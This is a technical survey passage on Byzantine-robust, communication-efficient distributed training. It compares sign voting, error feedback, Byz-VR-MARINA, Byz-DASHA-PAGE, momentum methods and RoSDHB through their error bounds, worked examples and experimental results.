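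Counting the votes differently would not help, because the server has no way to identify the hostile votes. Suppose it receives 48 positive and 52 negative votes. If all 20 hostile workers voted negative, the honest workers favoured positive by 48 to 32. If all 20 voted positive, the honest workers favoured negative by 52 to 28.

The condition fails on coordinates whose gradient is small relative to the noise. If the noise is normally distributed, p = 0.6 means that the gradient is about 0.25 times the standard deviation of the noise, and p = 0.625 means about 0.32 times. As the gradient shrinks near a stationary point, p approaches 1/2, and any fixed share of hostile workers is eventually enough to decide the vote. The theorem by Mengoli and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that p stays high enough throughout.

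Larger batches reduce the noise, so training can tolerate more hostile workers, but halving the noise takes four times as many examples. Mengoli and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with 27 workers. With batches of 64, training failed when more than 33% of the workers were hostile. With batches of 256, it still failed at 48% (13 of 27 workers), but with batches of 512 it succeeded. At 48%, the condition requires honest signs to be right more than 96% of the time. The evidence is thin, since they ran each setting once and the attackers had to estimate the true gradient from their own batches.

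A measurement by Bernstein and colleagues casts doubt on whether the ImageNet result would hold against such attackers. They tracked the ratio of gradient to noise while training a smaller network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. From about the fortieth pass over the data, the ratio was below 1.15 on every coordinate. With normal noise, a ratio of 1.15 gives p of about 0.875, the threshold in the condition when three of seven workers always vote wrong. The ImageNet runs used momentum, which would raise the ratio.

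### Failures with honest workers only

Discarding magnitudes protects training from rare, enormous gradients as well as from attackers. According to *Unbiased and Sign Compression in Distributed Learning* (2025), sign compression converges even when the noise is so heavy-tailed that its expected size is infinite, whereas unbiased compression diverges once the variance is infinite. But discarding magnitudes also removes information that honest training needs.

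Chen and colleagues give an example with three workers, no noise and no attackers. The workers' losses are ½(x − 1)², ½(x − 2)² and ½(x − 10)², so the average loss is lowest at x ≈ 4.33, the mean of 1, 2 and 10. Below x = 2, two of the three workers vote to increase x, and above it two vote to decrease it, so training settles at 2. The gradients there are 1, 0 and −8, and their average is about −2.33, far from zero. If the third worker's best value were 1,000, its votes around x = 2 would be the same. *Stochastic Sign Descent Methods* (2019) notes more generally that multiplying a worker's loss by any positive number can move the best model but never changes the signs that worker sends.

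signSGD can also fail with a single worker. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the loss ½|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, which is lowest at (0, 0). As long as x₁ + x₂ is positive, the gradient is (1.5, −0.5) or (−0.5, 1.5), depending on which parameter is larger. The two signs are always opposite, so each step raises one parameter by as much as it lowers the other. Starting from (1, 1), the sum therefore stays at 2 whatever the step sizes, and signSGD never reaches the minimum.

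### Error feedback and its cost in robustness

As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues proposed storing what compression leaves out. The worker adds its stored error to the new gradient step and sends the signs of the result, together with one number for the average magnitude. It then stores the difference between the result and what it sent, to use in the next round. In the example, the first gradient (1.5, −0.5) becomes the message (1, −1), and the worker stores (0.5, 0.5), both scaled by the step size. The stored error points in exactly the direction that plain signs miss, and it accumulates until the messages start to reduce the sum of the two parameters. They proved that the method converges at the same rate as uncompressed stochastic gradient descent, apart from a term that fades faster.

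With several workers, however, the extra number removes the protection of the vote. A Byzantine worker can report any magnitude, so if the server averages the messages, that worker again controls the result.

A related problem arises when the server adds up compressed corrections to keep an estimate for each worker. *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2026) points out that a Byzantine worker can then make its estimate grow without limit, even if each uncompressed message would have had a bounded effect. In its method, the server shortens any estimate longer than an honest one could be. For strongly convex losses, this gives an error floor that does not depend on the compressor. On two small image tasks, the method was the most accurate of twelve under a strong attack, but a rival that compresses momentum did better without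 an attack.

### Random signs for unequal data

Heterogeneous data require a different fix, in which the probability of each vote depends on the gradient's magnitude as well as its sign. In *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2020) have a worker whose gradient on a coordinate is u send +1 with probability (R + u)/(2R) and −1 otherwise, where R is at least the magnitude of any worker's gradient on that coordinate. The expected vote is u/R, so the expected total has the same sign as the sum of the gradients.

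At x = 2 in the three-worker example, the gradients are 1, 0 and −8. With R = 8, the workers vote +1 with probabilities 9/16, 1/2 and 0. A positive majority needs both of the first two votes, which happens 28% of the time. In the other 72% of rounds, x moves up towards 4.33, as it should. (Chen and colleagues achieve a similar effect by adding random noise to each gradient before taking its sign.)

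Random voting makes honest majorities smaller and so easier to overturn. If k hostile workers always vote wrong, the expected total has the right sign only if k is less than |sum of honest gradients|/R. When all honest gradients are equal and R is as small as possible, this limit is the number of honest workers, as in a vote without noise. In the three-worker example the limit is 7/8, so one hostile worker is enough to make the expected total's sign wrong. The limit shrinks to zero as training approaches a stationary point.

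In their experiments, this cost was smaller than the benefit. Jin and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with 31 honest workers, each holding images of only two or four of the ten digits. The hostile workers, which came on top of the 31, knew the average gradient and sent the opposite signs. Test accuracy was as follows:

| Hostile workers | Plain signs, 2 digits | Random signs, 2 digits | Plain signs, 4 digits | Random signs, 4 digits |
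|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 92.3% | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 92.7% | 87.3% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 47.4% | 84.5% | 81.5% | 92.3% |

These results use the best possible R, the largest honest gradient on each coordinate, which a real system would not know. Setting R too high weakens every vote, and in further tests it made accuracy under attack fall much faster.

Since voting is most reliable early in training, when gradients are large, Jin and colleagues also have the server give workers credit for agreeing with the majority and weight their later votes by that credit. On CIFAR-10 with five hostile workers, training diverged without these weights but nearly matched the attack-free accuracy with them. However, a hostile worker could vote honestly until it had earned credit and then attack, and once hostile workers win most votes, they receive the credit.

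### Workers' momentum

Momentum reduces the noise by averaging over past gradients. If this cuts the noise variance to a tenth in the vote among 100 workers, the ratio of gradient to noise rises from 0.25 to 0.8, and p rises from 0.6 to almost 0.8. The 80 honest workers then cast about 63 correct votes, which is a majority even if all 20 hostile workers vote against them.

Momentum also removes the need for symmetric noise. The gradient that is 50 one time in ten and −1 otherwise has a standard deviation of about 15. An average over roughly 100 such gradients has a standard deviation below 2 and a mean of 4.1, so its sign is almost always right. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods*, used this effect to prove convergence with constant batch sizes. Momentum can have the wrong sign on a coordinate only if its error there is at least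 as large as the gradient itself. The harm from wrong signs is therefore at most the momentum's total error, which shrinks as the averaging window grows.

Averaging over time does not help the three workers with best values 1, 2 and 10, because their gradients contain no noise. To handle unequal data, Jiang and colleagues combine momentum with random signs. Their theorems assume every worker is honest, so they do not establish how many attackers the combination tolerates.

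### One bit per round, and votes without a server

*FeedSign* (2025) uses voting to train larger models and reduces each client's report to a single bit for the whole model. All clients generate the same random direction, and each votes on whether to move the model forwards or backwards along it. When one of five clients was hostile, a large image model fine-tuned this way kept its accuracy, while a similar method that sends magnitudes failed completely. However, one attacker in five is a mild test for a majority vote.

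In *SignMuon*, Mishra, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply the vote to Muon, the matrix optimiser mentioned earlier, and train language models with up to 1.56 billion parameters on eight graphics processors. Their convergence theorems assume that the majority agrees well enough with the true gradient, which hostile workers would try to prevent.

SignMuon has no server, and its two ways of counting votes would differ under attack. In one, every machine receives all the other machines' bits and counts them itself, so each machine still has one vote. In the other, the network adds up the signs as one-byte integers and the machines see only the total, so a hostile machine could enter −100 instead of −1.

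## Byz-VR-MARINA and the compression of gradient changes

An unbiased compressor such as Rand-k preserves, on average, the magnitudes that one-bit votes discard, but it spreads out the honest workers' messages. The amount of spread depends on what the workers compress.

### Compressing raw gradients

Suppose each worker compresses its stochastic gradient g with variance factor ω and sends the result. Compression adds a variance of up to ω‖g‖². The mean squared length of an honest gradient is at most ‖∇f‖² + σ² + ζ², so the expected honest spread can reach

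(1 + ω)(σ² + ζ²) + ω‖∇f‖².

The last term shrinks as training approaches a stationary point, but the first does not. If a model has one million coordinates and each worker sends 10,000 of them, ω is 99, and the first term is 100 times the spread without compression.

This noise affects plain averaging much less than it affects a robust rule. Zhu and Ling (2021) proved in *BROADCAST* that, for strongly convex losses, unbiased compression does not raise the final error of averaging when every worker is honest. It only requires a step size 1 + ω times smaller, because independent compression errors largely cancel. These errors no longer cancel when the server takes a geometric median under attack. The bound on the final error then contains a term proportional to ωD², where D² limits the mean squared length of a stochastic gradient. This term remains even if all honest workers hold the same data.

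According to Zhu and Ling, an earlier method by Avishek Ghosh and colleagues removes a preset fraction of the compressed messages based on their norms and averages the rest. The server therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how many workers are Byzantine. In *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022) object that Byzantine workers can hide hostile vectors within the noise and get them past such a filter.

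Zhu and Ling's method, BROADCAST, reduces the noise before the server aggregates. Each worker and the server keep a common reference vector for that worker's gradient. The worker compresses only the difference between its gradient and the reference, and both sides then move the reference towards the gradient. To reduce sampling noise too, each worker uses a technique called SAGA, which stores an old gradient for every training example and uses these to correct new ones. The memory needed grows with the number of examples. The analysis covers only strongly convex losses and very mild compression. Gorbunov and colleagues calculate that for a typical well-behaved problem ω could be at most about 10⁻⁷, which amounts to sending the full vector.

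### One round of Byz-VR-MARINA

Byz-VR-MARINA, the method of Gorbunov and colleagues, also compresses differences, but between gradients at two successive models. The server keeps an estimate g of the gradient. A round has five steps:

1. The server sends g to all workers, together with the result of a coin toss that comes up heads with probability p.
2. Every worker computes the new model, x⁺ = x − γg.
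3. On heads, each honest worker computes its exact gradient at x⁺, using all its data, and sends it uncompressed.
4. On tails, each honest worker draws a random batch, computes the batch's gradient at x⁺ and at x, and sends the compressed difference.
5. On tails, the server adds g to every message. In both cases it applies a robust rule to the n resulting vectors, and the output is the new g.

On tails, all honest workers start from the same g, so their vectors differ only in the change that each worker adds. Compressing a gradient of length 1 with ω = 99 adds a variance of 99. If the gradient has changed by only 0.01 since the last model, compressing the change instead adds 99 × 0.01², or about 0.01, because the variance scales with the square of the length.

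Using the same batch at both models also helps, because an unusual batch shifts both gradients in nearly the same way and most of the sampling noise cancels in their difference. With two separate batches, none of it would cancel. Gorbunov and colleagues prove that the spread of honest messages on tails is at most a constant times ‖x⁺ − x‖², so hostile messages become harder to disguise as the model settles. With Rand-k, the server can also reject any message that contains more than k nonzero coordinates.

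The exact gradients on heads correct the errors accumulated in g, as in the clipping method for rounds with a Byzantine majority. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest choosing p so that these rounds together use about as much communication and computation as all the others. In the example, p = 0.01 achieves this for communication. A worker then sends 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 10,000 = 19,900 numbers per round on average, about a fiftieth of the uncompressed traffic. The same p works for computation if a batch contains at least 1% of a worker's data. Smaller batches would require a lower p.

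### Rate and error floor

After T rounds, the average squared gradient norm is at most

2Φ₀/(γT) + 12κζ²/p,

where Φ₀ is the initial gap in the loss plus a term for the error of the first estimate. (The theorem states the floor as 24cδζ²/p, and cδ is about κ/2.) The first term shrinks like 1/T, faster than the 1/√T of ordinary stochastic gradients, and σ² does not appear at all. This is possible because each worker has a finite dataset and sometimes goes through all of it. If the honest workers hold the same data, ζ² is zero and training converges to a stationary point despite the attack.

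Compression slows training through the step size. If workers use exact gradients throughout and their gradients all change alike as the model moves, the theorem allows γ = 1/(L + √A), with

A = (6(1 − p)/p) × (2κ/p + 1/(2(n − b))) × ωL².

With ω = 99, p = 0.01 and 16 honest workers whose messages the server averages (κ = 0), the step size γ is about 1/(44L). If three of the 16 workers are Byzantine instead, κ is at least 0.3 for any aggregation rule, and γ falls to about 1/(1,880L). Reaching the same guarantee then takes roughly 43 times as many rounds.

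The floor is also high. For p = 0.01 it is 1,200κζ², compared with order κζ² for robust training without compression. Much of this difference seems to come from the proof. Heterogeneity enters the honest spread only on heads, when workers send their whole gradients, and each such round replaces the old error of g with a new one of at most κζ². But the proof uses one average spread for both kinds of round and treats all aggregation errors as accumulating for about 1/p rounds. Accumulation has to be accounted for only on tails, where the spread contains no ζ². Treating heads and tails separately would reduce the floor to order κζ².

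Gorbunov and colleagues tested Byz-VR-MARINA on logistic regression, a simple classifier, with a strongly convex loss. Four honest workers and one Byzantine worker all had access to the same data, and compression kept 10% of the coordinates. The server averaged the messages in small random groups, a step called bucketing, and then took the coordinate-wise median. Byz-VR-MARINA was the only method whose error kept falling exponentially under every attack. Compression sped up progress per bit sent.

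In further tests, the honest workers held separate parts of the data and faced five Byzantine workers. Without compression, Byz-VR-MARINA did better than worker momentum against small shifts that resemble honest variation, but worse against flipped labels and flipped signs. With compression, it beat compressed stochastic gradient descent and a simplified BROADCAST under every attack except flipped signs.

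### Separate estimates for each worker

*Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* (Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues, 2024) improves the method by changing a single line. In the new version, Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0, the server adds each worker's compressed change to that worker's own estimate gᵢ instead of to the shared estimate g. The shared estimate already contains the effect of earlier hostile messages, whereas those messages affect an honest worker's own estimate only through the model.

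The difference is large for the coordinate-wise median. Suppose 16 honest workers each independently keep a random 10% of the coordinates (unlike in RoSDHB, where all workers keep the same ones). On any coordinate, usually only one or two of the 16 changes are nonzero, so their median is zero more than 99.99% of the time. Even if the messages are first averaged in pairs, the median is zero about 95% of the time. Byz-VR-MARINA therefore ignores most compressed changes and keeps using an estimate close to the last round of exact gradients. In version 2.0, the changes accumulate in each worker's estimate. After seven rounds, more than half of the estimates have changed on a typical coordinate, and the median starts to change too.

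Version 2.0 still needs rounds of uncompressed messages. Byz-DASHA-PAGE, the main method of Rammal and colleagues, removes them by handling sampling error and compression error separately. Each worker keeps a private estimate hᵢ of its own gradient, which it updates from batches and occasionally replaces with an exact gradient. The worker compresses and sends the latest change in hᵢ minus a small share a of the gap between gᵢ and the previous hᵢ. The expected gap between the two estimates is therefore multiplied by 1 − a in every round, so old compression errors fade without an uncompressed message.

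In theory, this also speeds up training when compression is mild and exact gradients take a lot of computation. With ω = 9 and batches of 32 out of 3,200 examples, compression and sampling slow training by a factor of about 32 for version 2.0 and 11 for Byz-DASHA-PAGE. Both methods have a proven floor of about (4κ + 2√(κ/(n − b)))ζ², without the factor 1/p.

Rammal and colleagues tested the methods on a dataset of phishing websites with 16 workers, three of them Byzantine. The theorems allowed step sizes of 0.0004 for Byz-VR-MARINA, 0.02 for Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0 and 0.012 for Byz-DASHA-PAGE. With step sizes tuned upwards from these values, both new methods converged faster than Byz-VR-MARINA under all four main attacks. The new methods also reached lower errors for the same number of bits when workers held different data, most clearly under sign-flipping and label-flipping attacks.

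A separate test measured the floor directly. Twenty honest workers formed two equal groups with different best models, and eight Byzantine workers imitated one group, so an honest worker might have sent any of their messages. Byz-DASHA-PAGE settled closer to the best model than Byz-VR-MARINA and fluctuated less. Byz-VR-MARINA therefore has a higher floor in practice, though the test doesn't show that the floor grows like 1/p.

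### Error feedback for biased compressors

All these methods require an unbiased compressor, which rules out Top-k. Top-k often works better in practice, but using it on raw gradients can make training diverge. EF21, a newer form of the error feedback that repairs signSGD, compresses the difference between a worker's gradient and an estimate that both sides hold:

1. The worker subtracts its estimate gᵢ from its current gradient.
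2. It applies Top-k to the difference and sends the result.
3. The worker and the server both add this message to their copies of gᵢ.

Suppose the gradient stays at (3, −1, 0.5, 0.2), the estimate starts at zero and the compressor is Top-1. Plain compression would send 3 for the first coordinate in every round and never send the others. With EF21, the first message changes the estimate to (3, 0, 0, 0), leaving a difference of (0, −1, 0.5, 0.2). The next three messages send −1, 0.5 and 0.2, after which the estimate is exact. In real training the gradient keeps changing, but by less as the model converges, so the estimate catches up.

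In Byz-EF21, Rammal and colleagues apply a robust rule to the n estimates. The robustness inequality holds however large a Byzantine worker makes its estimate. As in DeMoA, the server stores one full vector per worker. A second version, Byz-EF21-BC, also compresses what the server sends back by applying the same three steps to the model.

Byz-EF21 needs an exact gradient from every worker in every round. Its proven floor is about (4κ + 2√κ)ζ², and the √κ term is the larger one when few workers are Byzantine. For κ = 0.01, the floor is 0.24ζ², with 0.2ζ² from the √κ term. This term arises because Top-k errors can all point in the same direction. The errors of independent unbiased compressors partly cancel in the honest mean, which is why the corresponding term for Byz-DASHA-PAGE contains the number of honest workers.

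In tests with exact gradients and one coordinate per message, Byz-EF21 converged faster than Byz-VR-MARINA until both stopped improving. Byz-EF21 beat the newer unbiased methods on the phishing data under three of the attacks, but one of those methods, Byz-DASHA-PAGE, was clearly better on a second dataset under every attack.

### Momentum in place of exact gradients

Exact gradients are impractical when each worker holds a very large dataset. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with worker momentum. Each worker updates v ← (1 − η)v + ηg with an ordinary stochastic gradient g, and the three steps of EF21 then transmit v instead of the gradient. Momentum changes little from one round to the next, so the differences remain small even when single gradients are noisy. The method works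 with batches of one example, and its floor is 18κζ². It converges more slowly, at a rate of 1/√T, because the noise has to average out over time.

*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* presents Byz-DM21, which adds a second average, u ← (1 − η)u + ηv, and transmits u. The paper shows that u has about half the noise variance of v for small η. Halving η in a single average would have nearly the same effect. With η = 0.1, double momentum has a variance of 0.026σ² and its gradients are 18 rounds old on average. Single momentum with η = 0.05 has the same variance, to two digits, and an average age of 19 rounds.

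The more useful difference is that the vector the worker transmits changes more smoothly, so compression loses less of it. This is because a new gradient enters u with a weight of only η², which is 0.01 here, compared with 0.05 for the single average. As a result, one of the noise terms due to compression in the theorem contains η⁴ instead of η².

The variance-reduced form, Byz-VR-DM21, also corrects the first average for the movement of the model:

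v ← g(x⁺) + (1 − η)(v − g(x)).

Here g(x⁺) and g(x) are gradients computed on the same batch at the new and the old model, as in Byz-VR-MARINA. The correction removes the lag of ordinary momentum and improves the rate to T^(−2/3). It requires two gradient computations per round and assumes that the loss on each example is smooth.

The table compares the proven guarantees. Its last column gives the floor for 4 Byzantine workers out of 17, with p = 0.01 and κ = 4/9, the lowest possible value.

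| Method | Compressor | Exact gradients | Error above the floor | Floor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byz-VR-MARINA | unbiased | occasionally, sent uncompressed | 1/T | 12κζ²/p | 533ζ² |
| Byz-DASHA-PAGE | unbiased | occasionally | 1/T | (4κ + 2√(κ/(n − b)))ζ² | 2.1ζ² |
| Byz-EF21 | contractive | every round | 1/T | (4κ + 2√κ)ζ² | 3.1ζ² |
| Compressed momentum filtering | contractive | never | 1/√T | 18κζ² | 8ζ² |
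| Byz-DM21 | contractive | never | 1/√T | 32κζ² | 14ζ² |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | contractive | never | T^(−2/3) | 32κζ² | 14ζ² |

Halving the gradient norm takes 4 times as many rounds at a rate of 1/T, 8 times as many at T^(−2/3) and 16 times as many at 1/√T. But a round with exact gradients can require a hundred times as much computation as a round with small batches.

Liu and colleagues say their floor is smaller than those of all existing methods, including Byz-EF21. This is true of the order in κ, since κ is smaller than √κ when κ is small. With the constants from the theorems, their 18κ is below Byz-EF21's 4κ + 2√κ only if κ is less than about 1/49, which no rule can achieve once more than 2% of the workers are Byzantine. Byz-DM21 has the same order and a larger constant. These floors are upper bounds, so their ranking need not match the methods' actual accuracy.

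In the experiments, the momentum methods did well far outside the range where their bounds are informative. Liu and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten characters with 20 workers, 9 of them Byzantine. With this many attackers, κ is at least 4.5 and the floor is at least 81ζ². The workers sent 10% of the coordinates, and the server took the geometric median after nearest neighbor mixing. Accuracy was 80.4% without an attack and between 77.5% and 78.0% when attackers flipped signs, flipped labels or sent a small multiple of the reversed honest mean. It fell to 70.8% when they shifted their messages by a small multiple of the honest standard deviation to stay within the honest spread. The data were divided evenly, which probably kept ζ² low.

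On logistic regression, again with 9 Byzantine workers out of 20, compressed momentum filtering converged faster than Byz-VR-MARINA under all four attacks. Compressed momentum filtering sent the largest coordinate of each message, while Byz-VR-MARINA sent a random one, so part of the advantage may come from the compressor.

The tests of Byz-DM21 used the same dataset, with 8 Byzantine workers out of 20 and compression to 10% of the coordinates. Honest messages varied least under Byz-VR-DM21, and Byz-DM21 roughly matched Byz-VR-MARINA on this measure without computing an exact gradient. Byz-DM21 and Byz-VR-DM21 both reached a low training loss faster than the other methods, including compressed momentum filtering. The comparison with compressed momentum filtering is fairer because it also used Top-k, and the result suggests that the second average helps in practice. Byz-VR-MARINA also converged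 quickly, but its loss fluctuated strongly under attack.

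## RoSDHB and a shared random mask

Suppose two honest workers hold the same gradient (1, 1, 1, 1), and each sends one random coordinate multiplied by 4. They pick different coordinates with probability 3/4, and their messages, for example (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 0), are then at a squared distance of 32. If the server picks one coordinate for both workers, their messages are always equal.

A mask is the set of coordinates that a worker sends. With independent masks, the server compares a scaled-up value from one worker with a zero from another, and the difference counts as spread among honest workers. A common mask avoids this because all workers send the same coordinates.

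Compression error remains with a common mask. In the example, the server receives (4, 0, 0, 0) from every worker instead of (1, 1, 1, 1), a squared error of 12. If all workers were honest, independent masks would be more accurate because their errors would partly cancel. The average over 100 workers would have an expected squared error of 0.12, whereas with a common mask the error stays at 12 however many workers there are. But the common mask's error is the same for every honest worker, so it doesn't make hostile messages harder to distinguish from honest ones, and κ does not multiply it. It also averages out over time, because each round has a new random mask.

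When workers hold different data and each sends k of the d coordinates of its exact gradient, the earlier bound for independent compression becomes (d/k)ζ² + (d/k − 1)‖∇f‖². A common mask removes the second term but leaves (d/k)ζ², so the real differences between workers are still scaled up.

Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data*, proposed a common mask for their high-dimensional filter. The filter's error grows with the dimension of the vectors it compares, and a common mask lowers that dimension from d to k. They concluded that compression worsens their guarantee by at most a constant factor if k is at least the number of honest workers. However, their proof uses a bound on the compression error that shrinks as the batch size grows, and this bound does not hold in general. If every training example has the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1), the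 error is 12 for any batch size b, but their bound gives 16/b.

### Momentum at the server

RoSDHB (Robust Sparsified Distributed Heavy-Ball) comes from *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*. "Heavy-ball" is an older name for momentum. A round has five steps:

1. The server draws k of the d coordinates at random and sends this mask to all workers with the model x.
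2. Each honest worker computes its exact gradient and returns its values at the k coordinates. A Byzantine worker returns any k values.
3. The server multiplies the values by d/k and fills the other coordinates with zeros, which gives a vector gᵢ for each worker.
4. The server updates a momentum vector for each worker, mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ.
5. It applies a robust rule to the n momentum vectors and moves the model by −γ times the result.

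Byz-DM21 averages gradients at the worker before compression, whereas RoSDHB averages them at the server after compression. Over many rounds, the mask includes each coordinate in about a fraction k/d of the rounds, so the scaled-up values average to the true ones. A lemma in the paper implies that the spread of the honest momentum vectors settles at no more than (β + (1 − β)d/k)ζ². For β = 0.9 and masks that keep 10% of the coordinates, this bound is 1.9ζ², compared with 10ζ² at β = 0.

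Momentum also reduces the noise from independent masks, but not always enough. With β = 0.9 and masks that keep 1% of the coordinates, the spread would still be about 5.2‖∇f‖² if the gradient were nearly constant. With 4 Byzantine workers out of 17, κ times this spread is at least 2.3‖∇f‖², and the usual guarantee fails once the coefficient of ‖∇f‖² reaches 1.

### The bound and the comparison with Byz-DASHA-PAGE

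Gupta and colleagues assume that the average honest loss is L-smooth and that the honest gradients differ from ∇f by at most ζ² + B²‖∇f‖² in mean square, with κB² ≤ 1/7. For γ ≤ k/(23,200dL) and β = √(1 − 24γL), the expected squared gradient norm of a model picked at random from the run is at most

45Δ₀/(γT(1 − κB²)) + 216κζ²/(1 − κB²).

The error floor does not depend on the compression. The other term in the bound shrinks like 1/T and is proportional to d/k at the largest allowed step size. Sending a tenth of the coordinates therefore requires ten times as many rounds for the same guarantee, so the theorem does not show a saving in total traffic, even though each message is shorter.

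The constants are too large for the bound to be of practical use. With masks of 10%, momentum would average over about 19,000 rounds, and the bound would not improve on the trivial one at the starting model until after about five million rounds of training. For 4 Byzantine workers out of 17, the floor is at least 96ζ², compared with 2.1ζ² for Byz-DASHA-PAGE.

Gupta and colleagues ignore such constants when comparing the two bounds. On that basis, compression slows Byz-DASHA-PAGE less when there are many workers and few are Byzantine, while RoSDHB has the better bound when the Byzantine share is large.

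Unlike RoSDHB, Byz-DASHA-PAGE also needs a limit on how differently the honest workers' gradients change as the model moves. To show that this matters, the paper gives two workers the losses (L/2)x² + x⁴/12 and (L/2)x² − x⁴/12. Their average is smooth, but the rate at which the difference between their gradients changes grows without bound as x grows. The difference also grows too fast for RoSDHB's heterogeneity condition, so neither theorem covers the example. RoSDHB's assumptions are still weaker, because a gradient difference that stays bounded but oscillates ever faster can satisfy its heterogeneity condition while violating Byz-DASHA-PAGE's limit.

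The practical savings in worker memory are clearer. A RoSDHB worker stores two full-length vectors, the model and its gradient, while a Byz-DASHA-PAGE worker stores four because it also keeps the previous gradient and an estimate. For a billion parameters at 32 bits each, a worker needs 8 gigabytes for these vectors with RoSDHB and 16 with Byz-DASHA-PAGE. The server needs the same memory for both methods, including at least one vector per worker.

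RoSDHB workers do not have to send the positions of the coordinates they transmit. When a worker sends 10,000 out of a million coordinates, each position would take about 20 bits on top of 32 bits for the value, so omitting the positions shortens the message by 38%. This saving does not really depend on a common mask, because the server could give each worker its own random seed and work out the positions itself.

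### Experiments with RoSDHB

Gupta and colleagues compared RoSDHB with Byz-DASHA-PAGE using ten honest workers and one to nine Byzantine workers. The server used the trimmed mean. The attackers sent either vectors pointing against the honest mean or small shifts that stay within the honest spread. The main results are for the first attack with one or three attackers, and they report the same ranking of the two methods for the second.

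| Task | Coordinates sent | RoSDHB | Byz-DASHA-PAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 250 rounds | 10% or fewer | over 92.5% | about 88.5% |
| Handwritten digits, very unequal data | 10% | 93.7% | 71.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 300 rounds | 25% or more | over 70% | about 44% |

On the digits, RoSDHB with masks of 10% needed less than a quarter of the rounds to reach a given accuracy, and with masks of 30% it sent 89% fewer coordinates. It also did better with three attackers than Byz-DASHA-PAGE did with one.

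Smaller masks required more rounds, as the theory predicts. In some settings total traffic still fell because the messages were shorter, and in others it went up and down as the masks shrank.

The CIFAR-10 runs used batches of 128 images, which the theorem does not cover. In the baseline, Byz-DASHA-PAGE, the server applies the robust rule to the workers' accumulated estimates, but the pseudocode in the paper's appendix applies it to the latest compressed changes. This may be only a misprint, but if the experiments followed the pseudocode, they would understate how well Byz-DASHA-PAGE works.

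### Knowing the mask before reporting

A Byzantine worker in RoSDHB receives the mask with the model, but knowing the mask before it reports helps it little. The robustness inequality holds for any hostile vectors, even those chosen after the attacker has seen the mask and every honest message. And in each round, the attacker can add new values only at the k coordinates that honest workers also report.

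Letting attackers know future masks is more dangerous. The proof requires each mask to be random given everything that has happened so far. But to save traffic, Gupta and colleagues suggest that the server send one seed at the start, from which it and the workers generate all masks. Byzantine workers could then compute every later mask and choose their reports to steer the model towards points where the next coordinates misrepresent the gradient. It is unclear how much damage this could do, but the theorem no longer applies. Sending a fresh seed every round would avoid the problem, and each seed would take only a few bytes. *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* explicitly assumes that attackers may react to an announced mask but cannot predict it.

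That paper's method, FRPG-CS, chooses most of its mask from the workers' own reports. It divides the vector each worker has to send into 157 blocks of 50 coordinates. Each worker reports the squared length of every block, and the server selects the 13 blocks with the largest trimmed means. This gives Byzantine workers another way to attack, by exaggerating the lengths of unimportant blocks. Even an honest ranking can keep leaving out a block that matters to only one worker. The server therefore adds three random blocks after the reports are in.

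The convergence guarantee depends only on the random blocks. Even if attackers control the whole ranking, each remaining block has a 3/144 chance, or about 2%, of being sent. The ranking is meant to improve the typical case, but it weakens the worst case, since choosing all sixteen blocks at random would give every block a chance of about 10%.

In tests with a linear classifier for handwritten digits, replacing the three random blocks with ranked ones lowered accuracy under a strong attack from 86.8% to 83.1%. A larger comparison under the same attack, with 16 blocks per message, gave the following accuracies:

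| What workers send | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FRPG-CS mask | 88.5% |
| Common random mask | 88.3% |
| Each worker's own largest blocks | 87.3% |
| Everything | 86.0% |

The two shared masks did not differ statistically significantly in accuracy, but the random mask used about 16% less upload traffic because workers did not have to report block lengths. Sending all blocks gave the lowest accuracy, possibly because the attackers' messages no longer had to fit into 16 blocks.

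### Giving several workers the same data

RoSDHB's floor still contains ζ², because workers with different data compute different gradients whatever mask they share. If the data can be moved, the server can give several workers the same data, which is the idea behind gradient coding. Researchers first developed gradient coding to cope with slow workers, and *Binary Cyclic Gradient Coding* (2026) still uses it for that purpose and studies how it works with compressed messages.

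In *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026) propose LAD, a method that uses the redundancy to defend against Byzantine workers. Every worker holds the whole dataset, divided into n blocks. In each round, the server shuffles the blocks into a random circular order and assigns each worker s consecutive ones. Each worker sends the average of its s gradients, and the server combines these averages with a robust rule.

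Suppose there are four workers and four blocks, A to D, with gradients 1, 3, 5 and 7 for a single parameter. With s = 2 and the order A, B, C, D, the workers compute the pairs AB, BC, CD and DA. If everyone is honest, the messages are:

| Blocks per worker | Messages | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 4.33, 3.67 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 |

Averaged over all orders, each message's squared distance from the overall mean is ζ²(n − s)/(s(n − 1)). With 100 workers and ten blocks each, this is ζ²/11. The circular assignment also ensures that exactly s workers compute each block, which keeps the honest average close to the overall mean. Any other assignment with this property would do equally well by Li and colleagues' criterion.

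This method requires s times as much computation per round, and every worker needs access to all the data. It therefore can't be used with phones or hospitals whose data must stay where they are.

The server reshuffles the blocks every round, so differences between them act like gradient noise instead of heterogeneity. Worker momentum could reduce this noise without extra gradients, but Li and colleagues allow the Byzantine group to change from round to round, which rules momentum out.

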